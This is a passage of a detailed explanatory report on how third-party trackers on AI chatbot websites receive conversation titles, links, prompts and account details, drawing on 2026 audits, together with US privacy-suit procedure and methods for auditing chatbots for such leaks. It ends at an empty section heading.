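# Third-party tracking of AI chatbot conversations and US legal remedies

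## How web trackers work and how a US privacy suit proceeds

When opened in a browser, an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot is an ordinary website. Like most commercial websites, it usually loads code from other companies that count visitors, measure advertising or run a help desk. On a chat page, that code can pick up what a person typed, the title the service gave the chat, the chat's web address or the person's email address. A tracker is a company's code or server that receives data about visitors to someone else's website. A third party is any company other than the one whose website or chatbot the person is using.

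Users in the United States have begun to sue over third-party tracking of their chatbot conversations. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027), a study of 42 chatbots measured in May 2026, cites class-action complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. Judging such a complaint takes some knowledge of how a web page works and what a court decides at each stage of a case.

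### What happens when a page loads

When someone opens a web page, the browser sends a request to the site's server and gets back a text file. The file lists other things to fetch, such as images, fonts and scripts, many of them on other companies' servers. The browser fetches them all without asking the visitor. It normally runs each script inside the page with the same powers as the site's own code. The script can read the page's title, address and displayed text. It can also detect clicks, typing and form submissions, and send what it collects to its owner's server.

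Someone at the chat company adds the tracking script to the site, either directly or through another tool that loads it, so no break-in is involved. Many sites send the browser a content security policy, a list of the outside domains whose code it may run. Bekos and colleagues counted 56 outside domains in the policy of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and 66 in that of You.com. An entry on the list is only a permission, so a long list is a reason to inspect the traffic but not evidence that those domains received any data.

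Along with the data a script sends to a tracker, the browser sends a description of itself and sometimes cookies, and the connection reveals the visitor's IP address. A cookie is a small piece of text that a site stores in the browser, which sends it back with later requests to that site. Sites need cookies to keep people signed in, but a tracker can also use one to recognise a browser. For example, if Google's server stored a unique number in a cookie while someone read a news site, the browser may send the same number when a chat page makes a request to Google.

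How much of this tracking succeeds depends on the browser. Safari and Firefox limit tracking by default. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots in Chrome, which had no such protection, to get a baseline for the tracking that the sites themselves start. Trackers can also get around limits on their own cookies. A tracker's script can store a cookie under the chat site's name, read it back and include the value in its request. Meta's `_fbp` cookie works like this, and six of the 20 chatbots transmitted it to Facebook.

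A technician can watch all of that from the user's side. With server-side forwarding, the chat company sends the data to the tracker from its own servers, so the user's browser cannot detect or block the transfer.

### Why a company installs each tool

The most common trackers are analytics tags, scripts that report page views and actions to a measurement service such as Google Analytics. The site's owner can then see how many people visited, what they used and where they gave up. Related tags report software errors or compare two versions of a feature.

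Session replay tools such as Microsoft Clarity go further, recording what a page displays and what the visitor does. Staff at the company running the site can play the visit back to see where people got stuck. To rebuild the page, the tool has to copy its contents, unless the company sets it to mask the text.

A tracking pixel is a small script, such as the Meta Pixel, that reports page views and actions to an advertising company. A chatbot company that buys ads on Facebook can use this data to learn which ads led to sign-ups and to show more ads to people who visited and left.

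Advertising companies also use hashed emails to recognize a visitor to one site as an account holder on another. A hash function turns an email address into a fixed code. Nobody can run the function backwards, but the same address gives the same code on every site, so a company that already holds the address can compute the code and look for a match. OpenAI lists hashed emails and phone numbers, cookie IDs and IP addresses among the data it shares with social networks and large advertising platforms to promote its own products. Its help page describes these as identifiers that "don't show your real life identity", but also explains that partners can match them to a person's account. If that account is a Facebook profile under a real name, the match identifies the person.

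A support widget is the help bubble in the corner of a page, often run by an outside firm such as Intercom. Companies install it to answer customers without building their own system. They commonly pass it the user's name and email so that the support agent knows who is asking. The widget can send those details as soon as the page loads, even if the user never opens it.

Consent banners ask visitors to accept or refuse cookies and tracking. Companies use them because European law requires consent for most tracking cookies and some US states require a way to opt out of targeted advertising. A click on "accept" also helps companies in court, since consent is a defence to many of the claims users bring. Bekos and colleagues accepted every banner they encountered, so their results don't show whether refusing stops the trackers.

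### What is different about a chat page

The same tracker can collect more private information on a chat page than on a shop page. Bekos and colleagues give the example of a shop page titled "Men's Running Shoes". A tracker that collects the title learns that somebody looked at running shoes. A chatbot typically titles each chat with a short summary of what the user asked, and many services also use that summary as the title of the web page. On those pages, a tracker that collects page titles by default, as most do, receives a summary of a private question without any change to its code.

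Web addresses raise a similar problem because each chat usually has its own link. On some services, anyone with the link can open the chat. On others, only the signed-in owner can, but a tracker that receives the link can still use it to match its records of the same chat.

The page also displays the conversation, and often a sidebar with the titles of earlier ones. Unlike a news article, which looks the same to every reader, this text is specific to one user. That user has often signed in, since many services reserve chat history and file uploads for account holders. Jazlan and colleagues point out that signing in shifts tracking from browser identifiers to personal ones, such as a name and an email address.

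### What people tell chatbots

The harm depends on what people type. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan in February 2026. An AI model classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. The median user had disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

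The researchers then removed the messages in which people described themselves outright and had the model guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. It misclassified half the women as men and placed no user aged 45 or over in the right bracket. A tracker can therefore still infer a good deal about a user from a chat with the names removed, though some of those inferences may be wrong. The researchers also had Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while chats revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

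Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed 179,057 conversations from the same donation project and found personal health data in 21.31%. They rated 3.62% as a high to extreme privacy risk, for reasons such as a stigmatised condition or a precise location. The larger figure needs some care because their definition of health data includes diet, exercise and sleep habits. The volunteers were mostly under 35, and none was recruited in the United States, so neither study gives a rate for American users.

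People seem to regard chatbot conversations as private, though not uniquely so. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that more than 80% of survey respondents rated these conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They ranked above emails and social media posts and below text messages and phone calls, with no statistically significant difference from browsing history. A plaintiff can cite the survey to show that users expect privacy, but a defendant can answer that users feel much the same about the browsing records that trackers have collected for years.

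Company documents, like the research, suggest that people discuss sensitive matters with chatbots. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) acknowledge that people may turn to ChatGPT "during difficult or vulnerable moments" and bar ads from conversations about grief, housing instability, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. It advises users not to enter confidential or sensitive data that they would not want it to use, such as health status or sexual orientation.

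### Advertising inside chatbots

Until recently, chatbot companies mainly bought advertising, but some now sell it. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 for users of its Free and Go plans, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August the business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, and that 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

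Microsoft started earlier. Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising New Ad Experience, Diagnostics & Performance Snapshot* (2024) described Copilot ads that responded to a whole conversation, not just the last prompt. In late November 2026, Schwartz's *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot* (2026) included a user's screenshot of ads in a Copilot answer, though Schwartz could not reproduce them in about a dozen tries. He also noted that Google had twice said it had no plans for ads in its Gemini chatbot.

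Microsoft and OpenAI both choose ads based on what the user is discussing. Microsoft selects generic ads using the latest content of the current conversation, while personalised ads may also draw on chat history and saved memories. OpenAI works similarly. It says that advertisers never receive chats, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks.

When OpenAI picks an ad by analysing a chat on its own systems, it sends the chat to nobody else. The lawsuits instead concern code on the chat page that sends data to Google, Meta or another company, often because the chatbot's owner is advertising itself elsewhere. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with its marketing partners, but Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending conversation titles to Meta. They later confirmed that OpenAI had removed the trackers. A wiretap claim can depend on whether a title counts as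 part of the conversation.

Selling ads still gives a chatbot company more reason to track. Advertisers pay for evidence that an ad led to a purchase, and OpenAI says it may explore further measurement. The two flows are also harder to distinguish when the chatbot's owner is itself an advertising company. Gemini sends page titles to Google Analytics, but Jazlan and colleagues did not count this as third-party sharing because Google owns both.

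### How a US privacy suit runs

Congress has never passed a general privacy statute. Federal privacy law covers particular fields, such as health care and banking, so people who sue over web tracking mostly rely on older laws written for other technologies. The main ones are the federal Wiretap Act of 1968, the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 and the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988.

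U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that a suit begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant. The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The grounds U.S. Courts lists include that the plaintiff lacks standing, meaning a distinct injury connected to the case, and that the complaint states no claim the law recognises. On the second ground, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would be a violation, so a plaintiff who survives the motion has not proved anything about what the tracker received.

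The next stage is discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions. This may be the plaintiff's first chance to see the tracker's settings and the company's server logs. Either side can then seek summary judgment, arguing that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts and that the law entitles it to win.

Most tracking suits are proposed class actions, in which a few named people sue on behalf of many. A judge must first certify the class, which means deciding that the members' claims have enough in common to try together. That is hard to show if some users accepted a consent banner and others refused it, or if their browsers blocked different trackers. The judge usually rules on certification after at least some discovery, and may do so before or after summary judgment.

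The parties can settle at any time, although a class settlement needs the judge's approval. Most civil cases settle or end on a motion to dismiss or at summary judgment, and very few reach trial, according to the National Women's Law Center. In many published rulings on trackers, the judge was therefore ruling on what the plaintiff alleged and had not yet seen the network traffic.

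## How a tracker picks up the text of a chat

A tracker's script takes most of what it sends from the page's address, title and visible text. In other cases the chat company's own code sends the text, for instance by including a prompt in a request to another company. Either way, the data usually leaves the browser as labelled fields in a request, so anyone who records the browser's traffic can look for them.

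### The page's address

Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel both send the current page's address in a field named `dl`. On a chat page, the address is usually the conversation link, which ends in a long identifier. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing advertising tag and Google's DoubleClick tags also collect the page address by default. The identifier contains no words from the chat, but on some services the link is enough to open the conversation.

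A tracker may still get the link to a chat even if the address is left out of the data it receives. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of tests by the Madrid research institute IMDEA Networks, reports that ChatGPT and Claude sent a conversation identifier to Datadog, a service that monitors websites for faults. Datadog can rebuild the link from that identifier.

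Some chatbots put the user's words in the page's address. You.com included the whole prompt, and as soon as the user submitted it, Google's advertising scripts sent it on in fields named `tiba`, `url` and `ref`. The scripts did not need to read the title or the displayed text. According to LeakyLM, a web page that the IMDEA researchers published in May 2026, the address of a Perplexity chat contained only roughly the first 30 characters of the opening question, which can be enough to reveal its subject, and Datadog received that address.

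### The page's title

Google Analytics sends the title in a field named `dt`, and Google's advertising tags often use `tiba`. On Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, Jazlan and colleagues saw the title reach DoubleClick in `dt` and then Google Ads in `tiba`. LeakyLM records that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, instead sent its titles to DoubleClick in `tab`. TikTok's pixel put the address in `context.page.url` and the title in the nested field `auto_collected_properties.content_data.meta`. An investigator who searches only for `dt` will miss some of the leaks, so it is safer to search for the title itself.

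These scripts are written in JavaScript, which has several ways to get a page's title. Google Analytics normally reads the `document.title` property. Meta's script finds the page's title element with `document.querySelector("title")` and reads the text inside. Bekos and colleagues found this on all five sites where they traced the Meta Pixel, but give no reason. Both methods return the same words, so the most likely explanation is that two groups of programmers solved the same problem in different ways. TikTok's pixel used both methods on Writesonic, an AI writing service, and Google Analytics also used a third on the chatbot ZenoChat.

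Code that blocked only `document.title` would not stop Meta's script. A neutral page title, such as "Chat", would protect against both that script and trackers that read `document.title`.

### Why moving between chats triggers a report

On an older website, clicking a link loads a new page and runs the tracking script again. Many chatbots are single-page applications, which load once and then switch between conversations without reloading. A tracker that reported only when a page loaded would count several conversations as one page view.

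Tracking companies detect that a user has opened another chat by watching the page's address, which the site's code updates through the browser's history functions, `pushState()` and `replaceState()`. Google's *Measure single-page applications* recommends treating such a change as a new page view. The Meta Pixel also reports a page view when the history changes. TikTok does the same by default and describes this as "aligning with industry standard practices".

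The report includes the page's current title. After a new prompt, the report may go out before the chatbot has written a title, in which case the tracker receives a placeholder. When the user returns to an older chat, the report includes the existing title.

### From prompt to request: an invented example

Suppose a woman opens a chatbot at chat.example and types "Can my employer find out I was in rehab last year?" The site runs Google Analytics, a Google Ads tag and the Meta Pixel, and all three report a page view when the page's address changes.

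When a user presses Enter on the first question in a chat, her browser sends it to the chatbot's server, and the site changes the address from `chat.example/new` to `chat.example/c/7f3a91`. The trackers report a page view while the page title is still "New chat". A few seconds later, the chatbot titles the conversation "Employer access to rehab records", and the site's code makes this the page title. When she reopens the chat from the sidebar the next morning to reread the answer, the trackers report another page view, this time with the new title.

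| Moment | Recipient | Main fields, decoded |
|---|---|---|
| She submits the question | Google Analytics | `en=page_view`, `dl=chat.example/c/7f3a91`, `dt=New chat` |
| She reopens the chat | Google Analytics | `en=page_view`, `dl=chat.example/c/7f3a91`, `dt=Employer access to rehab records` |
| She reopens the chat | Google Ads | `url=chat.example/c/7f3a91`, `tiba=Employer access to rehab records` |
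| She reopens the chat | Meta | `ev=PageView`, `dl=chat.example/c/7f3a91`, the value of her `_fbp` cookie and the title |

None of these requests contains her question or the answer, but Google and Meta have learned what she asked about. The title would probably look like `Employer%20access%20to%20rehab%20records` in the raw log, because browsers replace spaces and some punctuation with codes. If the site had copied You.com's design, `dl` would have contained her exact question, starting with the first report.

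### Displayed and typed text

Session replay collects much more than a chat's title. Microsoft Clarity's script reads the text that each page element displays (`textContent`) and the contents of form boxes (`value`). On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Bekos and colleagues found that it copied the user's prompt from the input box before the chat had a title. A script that reads the box could in principle also collect text that someone typed and then deleted, but the researchers submitted every prompt, so their results don't show whether this happens.

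The chatbot's reply can leak in the same way. Jazlan and colleagues asked 20 chatbots for "pregnancy test near me". On three of them (Genspark, an AI search and office tool; SeaArt, an image generator; and ChatOn, a general chatbot), Clarity received the exact prompt and readable parts of the reply. The ChatOn text included a sentence about which pharmacies sell the tests. Clarity also picked up the user's name and email address because the sites displayed them on the page.

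Microsoft's own Copilot also used Clarity, but Jazlan and colleagues found no readable conversation text in the recordings, which contained an identifier for each message and the order of the messages. A chat company can therefore use session replay without capturing the text of conversations.

The two teams disagree about where Clarity copied chat text. Both tested Genspark and ChatOn, but Bekos and colleagues list ZenoChat, Writesonic and the writing tool QuillBot as the places where Clarity read the whole page. The sites may have changed their settings between the tests. Bekos and colleagues could also have missed compressed copies, because they searched for the text in plain and URL-encoded form, while Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the data before searching it.

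### Widgets

Genspark answered the pregnancy-test question with a Google map embedded in a frame, a page within the page. Its code put the prompt into the map's address, as `q=pregnancy+test+near+me`, and the browser requested the map from Google. Google's cookies may go along with that request, so if the user is signed in, Google could connect the question to their account. Google needs a search term or a location to draw a map, but not the user's full prompt. Jazlan and colleagues suggest that Genspark work out the places on its own server and send Google only coordinates or a cleaned-up query.

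Intercom's help bubble sends several kinds of data. When a chat page loaded on Claude or on Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, the widget sent Intercom an automatic "ping". On Le Chat it contained these fields:

- `email` and `name`
- `user_id`, the service's internal number for the account
- `user_hash`, a code derived for that user
- `company`, with an identifier and a name for the user's organisation

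The ping identifies the user and contains nothing from the chat. But on Claude and on Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, the widget also sent Intercom page details, including the title, which contained a keyword from the prompt. LeakyLM describes another connection on Claude that stayed open and sent Intercom the address of the current page about every two minutes for every signed-in user, whatever they had chosen in the cookie banner. Intercom could therefore work out which chats a named customer had visited and when.

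### Recorded clicks

Some analytics tools log every click so that the site's staff don't have to decide in advance which buttons to measure. Amplitude's autocapture feature records the text and HTML attributes (labelled properties in the page's code) of whatever the user clicked and of the elements around it. On an online shop, the recorded text might be "Add to basket". On Manus, the sidebar items were earlier conversations, and each had its title as both its visible text and an attribute, so clicking on one sent its title to Amplitude.

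Sentry, an error-monitoring tool, picked up titles on Manus less directly. When a user interacts with part of a page, Sentry records a technical description of that element, which on Manus included the `title` attribute. Changing the page title would not have fixed either leak, because the text came from the sidebar.

### Shared pages and phone apps

When a Grok user shared a chat, xAI created a public page with standard preview fields, which social networks and messaging apps use to display a link. The `og:image` field held the address of a screenshot of the conversation, and `og:image:alt` held words from the messages as a text description of that image. LeakyLM reports that TikTok's pixel read both fields and sent their contents to TikTok if the visitor had accepted non-essential cookies. Anyone with the link to the shared page could also open the screenshot without signing in.

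The IMDEA team later extended its tests to nine chatbots and eight Android apps for *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues. In reports on that study, Cornelißen lists Meta as well as TikTok as recipients of the shared Grok data, and Zahn, in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, adds Google.

Apps use some of the same routes because they often display web pages within the app. Rijo (2026) reports in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* that about 71% of the distinct endpoints the apps contacted came from these embedded pages rather than the apps' own code. For Grok, the figure was 98%. Apps can also send text directly. Zahn reports that Perplexity's Android app sent users' typed text to Wingify, a service for testing product changes.

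### The Stony Brook tracing experiment

A traffic log shows that a title went to Google, but not which click caused it or which line of code read the title. To find out, Bekos and colleagues at Stony Brook University used VisibleV8, a modified version of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Chrome. VisibleV8 logs the calls that scripts make to the browser's built-in functions.

They began with the 13 general-purpose chatbots that had leaked titles or prompts in an earlier test. They dropped ChatGPT and Grok, which had since removed the trackers, and two chatbots that let users talk to invented characters, since the title there was only the character's name. On the remaining nine they signed in and ran a separate session for each of five actions:

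- submitting a prompt, waiting for the answer and closing the browser
- submitting a prompt and then opening an older chat
- deleting an existing chat without submitting anything
- submitting a prompt and scrolling through a long answer
- submitting a prompt and clicking something unrelated, such as the settings icon

The prompt was always a request for pharmacies near a named city. The team searched each session's outgoing requests for the prompt and the title, then compared the results with the first session's. If a tracker received the title only after the user opened an older chat, opening that chat must have triggered the transmission.

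| Chatbot | Submit | Open older chat | Delete | Scroll | Click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenoChat | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| You.com | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Kimi | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Genspark | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Writesonic | yes | yes | yes | n/a | n/a |
| QuillBot | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Manus | no | yes | no | no | no |
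| ChatOn | no | yes | no | n/a | n/a |

Six of the nine chatbots leaked information about a chat when the user submitted a prompt. You.com put the prompt in the page address, and Clarity read it from the text box on ZenoChat and Writesonic. Kimi, Genspark and DeepSeek created a title so quickly that the first page-view report included it. All nine leaked when the user opened an older chat. Scrolling and clicking triggered only trackers that had already reported. Deleting a chat caused a leak only on Writesonic, where it sent Google Analytics a page-view report with the chat's title, so deleting an embarrassing conversation there could disclose its subject to Google again.

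For every request that contained the prompt or title, the team also identified the script that sent it and listed what that script had already read from the page. If a script read `document.title` and then sent the title to Google, the researchers treated the two steps as a chain. This is strong circumstantial evidence but not a complete trace, because the method doesn't follow the text through every operation in between. At least one tracker read `document.title` on eight of the nine sites. You.com was the exception, because its trackers took the prompt from the page's address.

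The "yes" entries in the table are more reliable than the "no" entries. One recorded leak shows that an action can cause it, but the team ran each session only once and may have missed others. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised concerns about the small number of measurements. Whether a title leaks on submission can depend on whether the chatbot or the tracker acts first, which a slower or faster connection might change. A check of a chatbot should include opening an older chat as well as submitting a prompt, because a test that stopped at submission would have found no leak in QuillBot, Manus or ChatOn.

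### Server-side forwarding

VisibleV8 logs only what happens in the browser, so it cannot record the chat company's server forwarding data to a tracker. A technician can see the browser send an event to that server but has to infer the forwarding from the site's settings and the fields in the event.

Grok's site used a server-side version of Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing tracking code. LeakyLM reports that once a user had sent three messages in a session, the browser sent that server an event named `sent_3_chat_messages`. The event contained the conversation link (in the `page_location` field), the chat's title, and two advertising cookies, Meta's `_fbp` and TikTok's `_ttp`. The researchers saw it only when they had accepted non-essential cookies. According to the paper, the server then forwarded the event to Meta's Conversions API and TikTok's Events API, which accept data from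 other companies' servers. The researchers could not observe this step, but there is no obvious reason to send Meta's and TikTok's cookies to a Google tool except to pass them on, which supports their account.

Claude's site used Segment, a service that collects events once and distributes them to many tools. The IMDEA team found a configuration file that listed eleven destinations for events from Anthropic's servers:

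- the conversion services of Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok, Reddit and Pinterest
- Google's Enhanced Conversions and its Floodlight advertising tag
- Amplitude, Iterable, HubSpot and Podscribe, which handle analytics, marketing and podcast advertising

The file's settings for Meta's pixel allowed the email address, browser description and country, and blocked the conversation title, account and organisation identifiers, billing type and two technical fields named `surface` and `version`. The block list may apply only to Meta, since LeakyLM lists the account identifier and subscription plan among the data in the server-side events, along with the page address and its conversation identifier. The conversation title, the most revealing field, is not on that list, so it seems not to have been forwarded.

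Claude's forwarding, like Grok's event, depended on cookie consent. The team did not see it after rejecting non-essential cookies, and Cornelißen reports the same result from the later study. For users who accepted, blocking Meta's pixel in the browser was not enough, because Meta could receive the same event from Anthropic's server. An ad blocker that uses a list of tracking companies' domains would probably also miss the events the browser sent, since they went through Anthropic's own domain.

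Other services also route tracking data through their own domains. Jazlan and colleagues saw Copilot send its Clarity recordings to an address on Microsoft's Copilot site. They also saw ChatGPT send data with fields from Datadog and Statsig, a feature-testing tool, to an address on its own site. An analyst who looks only at the domain would mistake these requests for ordinary traffic between the user and the chatbot, so each field in traffic to the chatbot's own domain needs checking too.

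### Accident or choice

Bekos and colleagues consider most of this capture inadvertent. The scripts they traced made the same general-purpose calls on a chat page as on a shop page. The privacy policies they read also suggest this, since several describe tools that measure page views and clicks without mentioning that on a chatbot these can reveal the subject of a conversation. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, corrected its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem.

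Jazlan and colleagues put more weight on the chat companies' part, attributing most of the exposures to "design or configuration choices made by the chatbot provider". Google lets a site's owner switch off page-view reports on history changes, or send reports with a `page_title` and `page_location` that the owner has written. The Meta Pixel has a similar switch, `disablePushState`, but Meta advises against using it. A chat company that accepted the defaults and followed the tracking company's advice would therefore send its page titles, so some of the responsibility also lies with Google, Meta and TikTok.

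The argument that companies shared chat text by accident is most convincing for titles in ordinary page-view reports. It is much weaker where someone at the chat company wrote code that handled the chat. Genspark's developers put the prompt into a request to Google Maps. You.com's developers put it into the page's address, although they may not have considered which trackers would read it there. Grok's event is the hardest to call a side effect. A static page has no chat messages to count, so somebody had to create an event for the third message and send the conversation link and title with it.

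The evidence on Claude supports both readings. Anthropic's block list shows that someone there had recognised the conversation title as data to keep from Meta. Yet Intercom's widget was collecting page titles on the same site, and those titles included a keyword from the prompt. Keeping the titles from Meta but not from Intercom looks more like an oversight than a plan.

Traffic logs cannot establish what a company knew. Better evidence would come from inside the company, including who turned on a setting, when, and whether anyone had warned them about it. This may matter in court because the federal Wiretap Act covers only intentional interception. A company that keeps the same settings after a warning will find it harder to say that it did not know what they collected. IMDEA told xAI about its findings on 17 April 2026 and, according to Cornelißen, had received no reply by the time of its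 September paper.

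## Auditing a chatbot for leaks: method and findings

An auditor can test a chatbot for leaks with an ordinary browser. Chrome's developer tools record the requests a page sends and save them to a file, which the auditor then searches for text from the chat. Three teams ran such audits in spring 2026: Jazlan and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, Bekos and colleagues at Stony Brook University, and the IMDEA researchers in Madrid. Their results for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok conflict, partly because their methods differed.

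### The browser and the test account

The auditor starts with an empty browser, since cookies from earlier visits can affect what the trackers load and send. The browser should also have no extensions. Bekos and colleagues cite a report on malicious extensions that copied users' conversations from ten AI platforms. An extension like that on the test computer would produce a leak that the chat company did not cause. A defendant can argue that the same thing may have happened on a plaintiff's computer.

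The account should also be new, with a name and email address that the auditor uses nowhere else. The Stony Brook team recorded the sign-up as well as the chat, because a tracker can collect an email address from the registration form. The Davis team began recording at the chat page, after setting up the account, so it would have missed anything a site sent only during sign-up.

The choice of email provider may affect an audit's results. Bekos and colleagues tested most of the general chatbots with both a Gmail address and an address on their own mail server. Trackers received 24% of all requests under the Gmail accounts and 19% under the others. Kimi, ZenoChat, ChatGPT and Manus sent titles or prompts to trackers roughly 12 to 24 times as often under Gmail, while You.com, Writesonic and Genspark sent them more often under the other address. Some of these differences could be chance, since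 each account had only one session, but an auditor who finds nothing with one kind of address should try another.

The auditor must also respond to the cookie banner and record the choice, so that others can compare the result with tests where a different choice was made.

### The prompt

Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into every chatbot. This question combines a health matter with a location, so it shows clearly why a leak would be serious. It works less well as a search term, because the team also searched for single words from it, including "test", which websites often use in their own traffic, for example in the names of feature tests. A match on "pregnancy" is much better evidence of a leak. An invented surname or street would be better still, because no tracker would send it by coincidence.

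The chatbot may leave the invented word out of the conversation title, so the auditor also has to record the title.

An audit needs more than one prompt because some chatbots leak only when the user opens an older chat. The Stony Brook team therefore submitted one prompt, submitted another in a new chat, and switched between the two chats. The Davis team stopped recording when the first reply was complete, so its study probably undercounts titles.

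### Capture, decoding and search

The recording has to include the body of each request as well as its address, because trackers often put page data in the body. It should also cover connections that stay open, like the one Intercom's widget kept on Claude. The saved file usually contains the cookies that keep the account signed in, so anyone who obtains it may be able to use the account. That is another reason to test with a throwaway account, and a reason for a plaintiff to be careful about handing over a recording made with a real account.

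Much of the data is in a form that a simple text search will miss. The Davis prompt could appear in several ways:

| Form | Text in the log |
|---|---|
| Plain | `pregnancy test near me` |
| URL encoding | `pregnancy%20test%20near%20me` or `pregnancy+test+near+me` |
| Words in a web address | `pregnancy-test-near-me` |
| Base64, which turns data into letters and digits | `cHJlZ25hbmN5IHRlc3QgbmVhciBtZQ==` |

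Decoding everything before searching is safer. Base64 encodes text in groups of three characters, so the same phrase comes out differently depending on where it starts in a longer text. A search for the last line of the table would usually fail if a tracker had encoded the whole page. Jazlan and colleagues undid the compression and common encodings, then searched for the prompt, its keywords, the title, the chat's address and identifier, and the account's name and email.

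The researchers also searched for hashed versions of each item, in upper and lower case, using about a dozen hash functions. This works well for email addresses, because companies hash the whole address. It would rarely find a hashed prompt, since one extra character changes the entire hash. But Bekos and colleagues found that the specialised health, legal and education tools that leaked chat text sent it in readable form.

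The definition of a match also affects the result. The Stony Brook team searched for the whole prompt or the whole title, which produces few false alarms but misses fragments. This method would often miss questions in Perplexity's chat addresses, which cut off long ones.

### Who owns the domain

The auditor next has to find out who runs the domains that received chat data. A domain's name doesn't always show who owns it: `doubleclick.net` belongs to Google and `clarity.ms` to Microsoft. Bekos and colleagues looked up the owners in public records and compared the results with lists from Disconnect and DuckDuckGo, which both make tracker blockers. Of the team's assignments, 88.9% matched both lists and 97.2% matched at least one. None conflicted with either list.

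Knowing who owns a domain doesn't establish what the data sent there was for. Google runs its maps and some of its advertising services under `google.com`, and Jazlan and colleagues had to use the rest of the address to tell them apart. Vendors can also receive data through the chat company's own domain, as Clarity did on Copilot. The Davis team classed those requests as first-party, so its count of third parties excludes them.

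An authorised domain does not necessarily receive data. ChatGPT's content security policy allowed Facebook, TikTok, LinkedIn, Bing and Reddit, but the IMDEA team saw no data going to any of them in the tests it published on 4 May 2026. Bekos and colleagues, who began testing two days later, recorded ChatGPT sending titles to Meta, so the IMDEA team's result did not prove that Meta never received them.

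### Earlier audits of websites and browser extensions

Researchers developed these methods on ordinary websites. In 2016 Steven Englehardt and Arvind Narayanan published a measurement of tracking on a million sites, using OpenWPM, a tool that opens pages automatically and logs the traffic. In 2020 they and Gunes Acar reported on outside scripts, including session replay tools, that took personal data from the pages that loaded them. *Leaky Forms* (2022), by Asuman Senol and colleagues, covered trackers that collected email addresses and passwords from forms before visitors submitted them. None of the three studies tested an AI chatbot. Chatbot audits are much smaller because a chat page usually needs an account and a conversation, whereas software can open a million public pages unattended.

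*Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), by Yash Vekaria, Zubair Shafiq and others, audited nine AI browser extensions and is the study most similar to the chatbot audits. Vekaria and Shafiq later worked on the Davis chatbot study. The extensions offer an AI assistant on whatever page the user has open, so they can read a patient portal or a bank statement as well as the user's questions. According to Jazlan and colleagues, the audit found that extensions shared page content, prompts and identifiers with trackers. Bekos and colleagues add that the page content could include what a user had typed into a form. The chatbot studies did not cover extensions, so someone who uses a chatbot both directly and through an extension may have leaks that neither kind of audit would find alone.

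### The UC Davis study

Jazlan and colleagues used Similarweb's traffic rankings to help pick 20 popular chatbots. The trade site PPC Land dates the first version of their paper to 30 April 2026 and the revision to 13 May, so the recordings were probably made in April. Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent data to at least one third party. The other three (Gemini, Meta AI and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai) contacted only their own companies' domains.

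The team counted 47 outside companies and 178 pairs, each consisting of one chatbot and one outside domain. A pair means only that the chatbot contacted the domain, sometimes just to fetch files from one of Google's servers, and not that it leaked a chat. Advertising accounted for 73 of the pairs, spread over 12 chatbots. SeaArt contacted 13 advertising companies in a single session, including Quora, Yandex and Yahoo Japan.

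A closer measure of leaks is the number of chatbots that sent a third party the conversation link or the identifier it contains, which was 15. They sent these to 29 destinations in total. SeaArt sent them to 12, Genspark to seven, and each of the others to between one and four. The paper's summary table lists the full link for only ten of the 15, and the identifier alone for ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Gemini probably should not be counted because, according to the same paper, it contacted no third party, so 14 is the safer figure to cite in court.

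Chatbots sent readable chat text to trackers less often. Clarity received it from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn. Separately, Kimi, Claude, Manus, Gemini and Genspark put the prompt or a keyword from it into the page title. The summary table again seems inconsistent with the body text, because it has no entry for the prompt under SeaArt or ChatOn.

Jazlan and colleagues also published a project web page that conflicts with their paper. The number of chatbots with a private mode is ten on the page and seven in the paper. According to the page, only eight of the 20 privacy policies name specific recipients, but according to the paper, eight policies fail to name the recipients the team observed. The paper is the better source to cite, and the recorded traffic would be better than either.

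### The Stony Brook survey

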